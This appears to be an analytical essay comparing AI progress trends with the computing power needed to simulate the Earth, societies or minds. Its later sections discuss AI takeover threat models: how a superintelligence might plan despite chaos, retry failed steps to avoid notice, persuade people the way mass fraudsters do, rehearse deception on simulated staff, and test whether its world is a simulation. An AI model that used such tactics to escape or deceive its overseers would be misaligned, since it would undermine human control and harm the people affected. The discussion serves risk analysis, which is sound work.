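Here p(t) is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These chances are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always failed about as many tasks of roughly that length as it always completed.

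METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis with 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used new and harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

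Doubling every 3.6 months, or 110 days, means growing tenfold in a year. That doubling time falls between the two January figures, so the time horizons alone don't show that growth sped up further during 2026.

The human times are the weakest part of the data. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but an individual time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would stay the same.

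A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. The tenfold growth in time horizons therefore can't be used as r in T = G / r, because r has to be the growth rate of computing power.

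AIs are also weaker at work that a computer can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models were at least "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics.

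This matters for simulation because only some of the work is easy to check. An AI that translates an ocean model to run on faster chips can compare the new program's results with the old one's. But if it invents a coarse model of how a society responds to a famine, it may have to wait for a famine to check the results.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that Anthropic shared about its research. The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably caused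 most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how much the algorithms get out of that power. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
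2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, the labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. With that included, Cotra guesses that researchers' labour now counts for about ten times as much as it would without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour only doubled the pace, even in software research, which doesn't require building factories first.

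Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that growth in training compute did not speed up over the same period. He takes this as evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. This observation doesn't test the milder form he finds more plausible, in which a shortage of computing power stops the speed-up once progress reaches several times today's pace.

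A less dramatic explanation is also possible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated) notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, so they may have had the same boost a year later. Such a boost happens once and doesn't compound. The public evidence doesn't rule out this explanation, though METR's unpublished evidence may.

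### Seven times as fast at OpenAI

The steepest trend comes from OpenAI's records of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models from different companies by how well they make these predictions. The score, called log-perplexity or loss, is lower for better predictions. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

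overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the scores. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct next piece. GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40 percent. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI models on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

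The new rate of progress may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, progress was unusually slow before February and has partly been catching up since. This seems a good reason not to extrapolate the new rate far.

Loss also misses much of what makes models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared publicly downloadable models that had the same loss but different ages. Among these models, scores on a general index still rose over time, about half as fast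 as the scores of the best downloadable models.

The sudden change in OpenAI's loss has no clear counterpart in the general indexes of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that this is because some models make better use of long written answers than others. Until someone tests it, a sevenfold faster fall in loss is poor evidence that AI systems are becoming capable seven times as fast.

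### Chips and electricity

Hardware has grown more slowly than the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, and that leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If both rates hold, the electricity that AI chips need roughly doubles every year (3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1).

The use of AI chips can grow this quickly partly because they started with a small share of the world's electricity, which is much easier to double than the whole supply. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and that their use had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017. If the electricity used by AI chips doubled every year, then in about six years they would need as much as the world now generates.

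Rising AI revenue could make the supply of chips grow faster for a while, but chips come from factories that take years to build. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration arose because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. For example, if a company with 90 percent of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and one with 10 percent grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

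General-purpose supercomputers, which run most physics-based Earth models, have grown more slowly still. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list did about 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second in 2015 and 1.8 × 10^18 in 2025, a 53-fold increase, or about 1.5-fold a year.

### Earth models over the decades

ECMWF began daily forecasts in 1979 with grid points about 200 km apart. The spacing halved about every eight years on average until it reached 9 km in 2016, and it was still 9 km ten years later.

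Record-setting runs show a similar pattern. In 2013 Yoshiaki Miyamoto and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate twelve hours of the world's weather with cells 870 metres wide. The 220-metre run in 2026 used cells a quarter as wide, which means the width halved twice in thirteen years. By the cube rule, this takes about 60 times as much computing. Fugaku, which ran the 2026 simulation, is about 40 times as fast as the K computer, so faster hardware could account for most of the improvement.

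Kilometre-scale models have also become faster, though the comparison is rough. In 2018 Oliver Fuhrer and colleagues ran a model of the air over most of the globe, with 930-metre cells, at about 16 simulated days per day, or about 38 when rescaled to 1.25 km cells. Seven years later, ICON's record was 145.7 simulated days per day, less than four times as fast, and it used about four times as many chips. But ICON also simulates oceans, land and the carbon cycle, so comparing speeds alone understates the progress.

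Weather forecasts have become useful about one day further ahead each decade. The table compares these trends as yearly growth factors. The trends have different units, so a higher factor doesn't mean a trend matters more.

| What grows | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Length of software task that AIs can do | 10 |
| Computing used in the largest AI training runs | 4.5 |
| Computing power of the world's AI chips | 3 |
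| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 1.5 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4 |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 1.12 |
| Fineness of ECMWF's grid, 1979 to 2016 | 1.09 |
| Length of a useful weather forecast | 1.01 |

Hardware has mattered most so far for simulations with kilometre-wide cells. AI weather models are an exception, since they cut the energy needed for a forecast about a thousandfold within a few years. That saving came from a better method, and progress in methods grows with AI ability. It didn't make forecasts useful weeks further ahead, because measurements and chaos limit them more than computing does.

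AI ability could matter as much as hardware for simulating the Earth at the level of minds, because somebody has to discover how little computing a faithful copy of a person needs. Only hardware matters much for simulating it atom by atom, since no algorithm can reduce the number of atoms.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress,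 while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd had been more bullish than most, but he too underestimated progress. He predicted that AIs would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

People who study AI progress for a living made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

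Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, may have given up on a good forecast too soon. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative, because METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November the best public models reached 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

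### Applying the record to the gap

This record should make people expect superintelligence sooner, but it is weaker evidence about planet simulation. These forecasts were about test scores, revenue and the pace of research, not about when a computer would simulate a whole society, let alone a planet.

A forecast can also be far off on a test score but only slightly off on timing. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of four is only about seven months late. Scores on a test like FrontierMath can rise from low to nearly perfect within a year, so a small error in the date may produce a large error in the score. A government that expected AI advances a year too late would be making a serious mistake, but a one-year error would hardly change a 95-year wait for enough chips to simulate atoms.

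If superintelligence arrives sooner than expected and hardware progress doesn't speed up, the gap will be wider at that point. Simulating everyone's thinking in real time would take about 170 times the combined computing power of today's AI chips, at an estimated 10^15 operations a second per brain. With that computing power tripling every year, the shortfall would be a factor of 57 if superintelligence arrived in one year and a factor of two if it arrived in four. The gap would close in a little under five years in either case.

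An early superintelligence would bring that date forward only if it sped up the building of hardware or found a way to simulate a mind with much less computation. Both are plausible, and forecasts of physical growth have sometimes been far too low as well. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, a level it passed in 2016. People who expect factories and power plants to grow slowly, because they always have, could make the same mistake.

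Some forecasts about simulation have instead been too optimistic. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. He later helped found the Human Brain Project, which the European Union supported for a decade. It ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain. Computers had become faster, but neuroscientists still knew too little about how brains work to simulate a human one.

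The record of AI forecasts should therefore raise the odds of the gap closing quickly most for plausible and convincing simulations of minds, where better algorithms could save the most computing. It should raise them less for predictive simulations, which also need measurements that nobody has made, and barely at all for atom-level simulations. If the world's future computing power turned out to be a million times greater than forecast, that would remove six of the 45 orders of magnitude between today's chips and an atom-level simulation of the Earth.

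## What depends on the size of the gap

If superintelligence arrives while the gap is still wide, it will have to plan without a simulation of the planet. Some sceptics think this would stop it from outplanning humanity. The size of the gap also matters to a proposal for persuading a hostile AI to spare people, which works only if the AI is unsure whether its world is a simulation.

### The world is not a chess game

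The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the sceptics' case in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), from his newsletter *Understanding AI*. He thinks the success of chess computers has misled people about what AI can do. When he was a student, he and two classmates wrote a chess program that checkmated their professor. It listed every sequence of four moves, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best first move. When Lee wrote his essay, the top chess program was rated 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2839. By the usual rating formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against that program.

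Looking ahead works in chess because the program contains a perfect simulation of the game, but nobody has one for a war or a market. Generals discover during the battle which of their assumptions were wrong, and companies find out what customers want by trying to sell them something. Lee adds that much of the knowledge an AI would need is in people's heads and private databases, not in public data. In a follow-up essay, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argues that an AI can't use a simulation to get around its ignorance of the world, because "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

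A reader objected that the difference between chess and the world is only one of degree. Chess has too many possible games for a computer to search them all, so chess programs also rely on rules of thumb. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat nearly all human players at StarCraft, a war game in which each side can see only part of the map. This shows that an AI doesn't need perfect information, but it doesn't answer Lee's point about data, because AlphaStar practised in exact copies of the game, which a general can't do for a future war.

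Lee also expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks once it had learned what people know. He argues that a physics student who has read 20 textbooks gains little from reading another 180. This prediction has failed in mathematics, where an AI at OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. But a computer can check a proof without measuring anything, so Lee's argument should be weakest in mathematics.

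### How experts plan

Human experts don't simulate much either. Sotala describes a model of expertise by Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied the fire lieutenant. An expert usually recognises a situation as a familiar type, such as a typical garage fire, and so knows what to aim for, what to watch, what to expect next and what people normally do. Novices are more likely to compare all the options carefully, and they often do badly because they don't know what matters.

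Experts turn to mental simulation when a situation is unfamiliar. A firefighter might imagine attaching a rescue harness at different points on a trapped person, and reject those that would cause injury. Klein found that such simulations rarely have more than about three moving parts and six steps. The firefighter's model contains only a body, a harness and a rope.

An AI could plan better than people by using coarse models that are only somewhat bigger and better than theirs. It might track thirty interacting factors instead of three, which would still be far short of simulating the whole Earth. It could also recognise more types of situation, because it could learn from far more cases than anyone sees in a lifetime.

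But both skills need feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison by James Shanteau, which found expertise among weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may wait years to find out, or never do so.

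An AI could make up for some of this by pooling experience. One parole officer sees a limited number of cases, but an AI could learn from every parole decision in the country. It couldn't do the same for world wars, because there have been only two. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence and might master fields that are too hard for people today. This conclusion is quite convincing, given how small human mental simulations are.

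### Planning in spite of chaos

Chaos rules out some plans. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and so on until somebody builds the factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain, because at several points the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

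Some people go further and argue that a superintelligence couldn't be much more capable than people, since planning takes prediction and much of the world is chaotic. Critics reply that if chaos made planning useless, people couldn't plan either, yet they have travelled to the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. This reply works against the broad argument but is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that chaos limits particular abilities and agree that many tasks leave room to do much better than people.

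How much a superintelligence could gain depends on how many of the world's regularities people have already found. Critics see no reason to think people have found nearly all of them. The potential gain probably varies by field. Weather forecasts are already fairly close to their limit, so a superintelligence could gain little there. It could gain far more in designing medicines, where people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible molecules.

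Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is still possible. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence.

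### Control instead of prediction

A planner who can intervene often doesn't need to predict very far. A pendulum that points straight up normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. For a weight on a light rod of length l, the condition is

a²ω² > 2gl

Here a is the distance the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of shakes per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 20-centimetre rod and a pivot that moves one centimetre each way, about 32 shakes a second are enough. The motor needs no sensor or forecast. Similar shaking can also steady a double pendulum, which otherwise swings chaotically.

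Where shaking isn't enough, frequent corrections can replace precise measurements. In Heninger's pinball example, an error in the ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce. To keep the error below two centimetres, a machine that can nudge the ball after every bounce has to measure its position only to within four millimetres. If the machine can intervene only after every sixth bounce, it has to measure to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. To predict twelve bounces without touching the ball, it would have to measure the position to within the width of an atom.

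But control requires equipment that someone has to install and keep running. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather slightly by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust the seeding every day as new errors grew. A mature hurricane releases well over a hundred times as much heat as the world's power stations produce in electricity, so overpowering one is hopeless. A small push weeks earlier could in principle prevent it, but choosing the right push would require forecasting further ahead than the weather is predictable.

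People are harder to control than pendulums because they can resist. They may notice the interference, undo it, or make some choices by rolling dice. An AI that already ran the world's power stations and armies could constantly correct its mistakes. Before a takeover it wouldn't have that power, so this kind of control explains how an AI could keep power much better than how it could get it.

Good planners also avoid steps they can't predict. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table. An AI could also choose plans that tolerate surprises. A plan with twenty steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, works only 12 percent of the time. If the AI can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan works 82 percent of the time,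 even though the AI's predictions are no better. But retries take time, and each failure gives people another chance to notice what it is doing.

Similarly, an AI wouldn't need to predict each person's exact response to persuade people. According to AI Impacts, even the most accurate possible copy of a chaotic brain would stop matching the original's detailed activity within about a second, so an AI couldn't test sentences on a copy of someone and count on the exact response. But a fraudster who writes to a million people and fools one in a thousand has a thousand victims, without knowing in advance who they will be.

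### Experiments take time

The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that an AI would need experiments. Lee points to Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. A more intelligent inventor would have needed fewer tests. If each test could rule out half of the remaining materials, eleven would have been enough, because 2^11 is more than 1,600. But showing directly that a filament lasts 1,000 hours takes six weeks, however clever the inventor is. Eleven such tests in a row would take fifteen months. Testing all 1,600 materials at once would take only six weeks but require 1,600 lamps.

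When Lee put this problem to Bostrom, Bostrom replied that a superintelligence could choose designs that don't depend on precise measurements, like Lego bricks, which click into place without anybody measuring them. This should often work when the designer knows which quantities are uncertain, but it works less well when the problem is something nobody has thought of. People find out about such problems by running experiments.

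Reasoning can't supply information that the data don't contain. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* starts from this remark and argues that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn, and that intelligence saves steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

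An AI that saw three frames of a falling apple could think of both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, but it couldn't tell which was right, because no webcam could measure the difference. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about one centimetre further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories disagree by only about a billionth of that centimetre, which is less than the width of an atom.

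Enough data can replace later experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while measuring it in the laboratory could take biologists months or years. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had measured over roughly fifty years. This supports Lee's claim that realistic simulation needs real data first, and it also shows how much an AI can do with published data.

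Physical tests may take up most of the time even when the design is quick. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after tests on tens of thousands of people. An instant design would have saved two days. An AI building a weapon wouldn't wait for a regulator, but it would still have to find out whether the weapon worked.

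The need for experiments would therefore slow a superintelligence down and could give people a chance to see what it was doing. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues against relying on the hope that an AI would have to experiment so extensively that people would have many opportunities to stop it. How much safety the need for experiments provides depends on the AI's plan. Developing a new kind of molecular machine might take years of visible laboratory work, but breaking into computer networks requires hardly any physical experiments, and an AI can practise on copies of the software.

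If the gap at the level of minds were narrow, an AI could rehearse more of its plans. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, that could run 1.7 million simulated people in real time. An AI could use it to simulate 1,700 versions of a 1,000-person company at once, and choose the approach that fooled the most versions. The AI wouldn't have scans of the real employees' brains, so the simulations would only be plausible, and it would still have to learn about the actual company. If a faithful simulation of a person took ten million times as much computing, the same chips couldn't run even one person in real time. The AI would then have to rely on coarse models of people, as human fraudsters and politicians do.

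### A bargain with an AI that has taken over

Suppose an AI takes over and has no interest in people's welfare. A common example is a *paperclipper*, which wants only to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a way to give even this AI a reason to leave people alive. Rolf Nelson described an early version of the idea on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom discussed a related idea in 2014.

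The proposal assumes that some civilisations like ours succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their aims, and go on to settle much of the universe. It then works as follows:

1. The successful civilisation runs many convincing simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI.
2. In some of them, an AI takes over. To earn a reward, it has to prevent other dangerous AIs, avoid harming people, and change its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years.
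3. It has to make this change before it becomes intelligent enough, or learns enough about its world, to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. Let p be its estimate of the chance that it is in one of these simulations, R the reward, and C what it would lose by sparing people in reality. A paperclipper should accept if

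pR > (1 − p)C

With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, it should accept if p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The size of p depends on how many simulations there are. If a fraction s of civilisations succeed, and each successful one runs k simulations of an AI takeover, simple counting gives

p = sk / (sk + 1 − s)

If one civilisation in ten succeeds and each of those runs one simulation, p is 10 percent, which is just enough. If only one in a million succeeds, each successful civilisation has to run about 100,000 simulations to reach the same p.

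An AI that spares the Earth may lose much more than one planet. Clearing the Earth to build factories could let it start settling space sooner, and the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of what it could otherwise reach. He thinks enough people would be willing to give it one part in ten million as a reward, ten times the loss.

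He doesn't think the plan is reliable protection. The AI might not take simulations seriously. It might also kill many people during the takeover, because beating its rivals would be worth far more to it than a few extra planets.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued against bargains of this kind in 2022, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. An AI that wants paperclips will help people only if that gets it more paperclips. To strike a deal before releasing an AI, people would have to understand its mind well enough to know it would keep its word. Soares thinks anyone who understood AIs that well could build a friendly one instead.

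Matolcsi replies that his plan doesn't require this understanding from people today, because the successful civilisation has its own superintelligent AIs to check what the simulated AI has done. He also asks for something simple, since the AI only has to work out that the simulators would probably reward it for leaving people alone, not what people would ideally want.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares questions whether successful civilisations would have enough resources for the bargain. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each quantum event splits history into a branch for each possible outcome. People in the branches that succeed would have to give up resources on behalf of those in the branches that fail. If our success depended on 75 fifty-fifty events all going the right way, only one branch in 4 × 10^22 would succeed, and its inhabitants wouldn't have enough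 stars to give up even one for each of the other branches.

Matolcsi answers that the payment could come from civilisations that resemble ours but split off much earlier. Over fifty years, small chance events determine which people are born. Soares agrees that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they could start fifty years ago. But he argues that the earlier the split, the more failed civilisations the survivors have to rescue, and the less reason they have to choose ours.

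Soares also thinks the number of simulations doesn't matter. A paperclipper cares how many paperclips exist in all of reality, not how many copies of it are having the same experience. It would compare what the successful branches offered with what it could take for itself, whether those branches ran one simulation or a trillion. Soares thinks an AI that cared mainly about its own experiences would treat the simulations as a threat and ignore them, so that nobody would have a reason to make such threats.

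Matolcsi largely accepts the point about paperclippers. He says he wants to offer a trade rather than trick anyone, and that a simulated AI would usually be better off than if nobody had created it. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may not reason as perfectly as Soares assumes. This seems sensible, since the simulations would take few resources compared with the planets.

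Their longest disagreement was about whether the simulators could imitate the right AIs. Soares argued that the simulators would mostly invent AIs that never arose in any real history, so a real AI could conclude that it was probably not one of their inventions. On this view, the simulators are like a physicist who finds gas spread evenly through a box. The physicist can easily invent a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but it is almost impossible to find one that would return to a corner of the box if time ran backwards, as the real gas would if it had started there.

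Matolcsi replied that a young AI would be no better than the simulators at telling which histories were real. He offered to bet $100, with judges to decide who was right. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded the point. He accepted that the simulators could wait until real aliens were about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that AI instead of inventing one.

But Soares argues that the simulation is unnecessary in that case, because the successful civilisation could buy the AI's makers from it directly. Aliens might also buy people for their own reasons, so he expects the result to be strange and not necessarily pleasant.

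### Whether the AI could tell

The bargain fails if the AI can quickly establish that its world is real. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, lists several ways it could. A training environment usually contains little more computing power than it takes to run the AI, whereas the real world contains vastly more. The real world is also large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from. If the AI makes brilliant trades on the stock market, a billion human trades will follow, a reaction that the designers of a simulation would find very hard to fake.

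An AI could test any simulators' computing power by renting a large number of chips, using them to factor a very large number, and multiplying the factors together to check the answer. The simulators would have to find the factors themselves or tamper with the AI's mind so that it believes it has checked them.

These tests work well against today's developers, whose simulated worlds are small, but they are less convincing against the kind of simulator Matolcsi has in mind, a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies. He thinks such a civilisation could also interfere with the AI's senses and thoughts if necessary, although he isn't sure this would be ethical. According to the page on Soares and Yudkowsky's website, an AI might worry about such powerful simulators but would have no reason to assume they wanted it to be kind to people. Soares also says it would be very hard, even for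 another superintelligence, to fool a superintelligence about whether it is in a simulation.

A simulation meant to influence one AI might need little detail. In a story in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (2024), a farmer asks a question-answering AI why anyone would simulate his whole life just to influence its decisions. The AI replies that he doesn't exist outside the one sentence it has heard him say. Such fragments would be easy to produce for an AI that receives only text. A simulation for an AI that has taken over the world would need more detail, because that AI could examine its surroundings with cameras, telescopes and laboratories, and question the same people again the next day.

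Simulating the people in full would still use almost none of a galactic civilisation's computing power. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, simulating eight billion people for a century would take about 2.5 × 10^34 operations. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could do that in 25 billionths of a second. Even if each brain needed ten million times as much computing, it would take only a quarter of a second.

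Simulating every atom of the Earth would be out of reach. Each simulated second takes about 10^68 operations, which would occupy the same computer for about 3 × 10^18 years. Matolcsi suggests that if simulations weren't good enough, the successful civilisation could use real planets, let life evolve on them, and hide the rest of the universe behind fake stars. A real planet needs no computer to keep track of its atoms, so an AI there could examine them as closely as it liked without discovering who was watching.

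### A wide gap or a narrow one

The AI in the bargain needs enough time to bind itself before it learns too much. Matolcsi accepts that this may be difficult, because the AI has to make sure that its more intelligent successors keep the promise too. To do that, it would have to solve the problem its makers failed to solve.

A wide gap that closes slowly gives the AI this time. Suppose it takes over with today's AI chips, which do about 5 × 10^22 operations a second, and checks everything it computes. A simulator with one of Bostrom's planet-sized computers could keep up in real time until the AI's computing power had grown by a factor of about 10^19, which would take 40 years if it tripled every year. The AI couldn't expose the simulation during those decades just by using more chips, so it would have a strong reason to make the promise early.

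Soares's side is stronger if the gap is narrow and closes quickly. If computing power grew a hundredfold a year, closing the same gap of nineteen orders of magnitude would take less than ten years. The simulators could then run the simulation more slowly without the AI noticing, but every simulated year would use more of their resources. The AI might reasonably conclude that nobody would devote so much to testing it. It could also soon run convincing simulations of its own, learn where they tend to fail, and look for the same faults in its own world.

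An AI that could simulate whole societies with little compute could also copy the scheme. A reader of Matolcsi's post pointed out that a victorious AI could simulate young AIs and reward the ones that ignored people and pursued their own goals. If AIs won far more often than people did, they could run many more simulations. Matolcsi replies that the rewards take more resources than the simulations. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save the Earth, whereas a paperclipper has no special attachment to the Earth and wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain another.

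If simulations took less compute, a successful civilisation could run more of them and so raise p, which would help Matolcsi's proposal. But simulating minds already takes so little of a galactic civilisation's resources that reducing this further would hardly change the bargain, while a shorter period of uncertainty could ruin it. His proposal therefore has a better chance if the gap closes slowly. This would also help people before a takeover, because an AI that couldn't rehearse its plans on simulated societies would have to test more of them in the real world, where somebody might notice.
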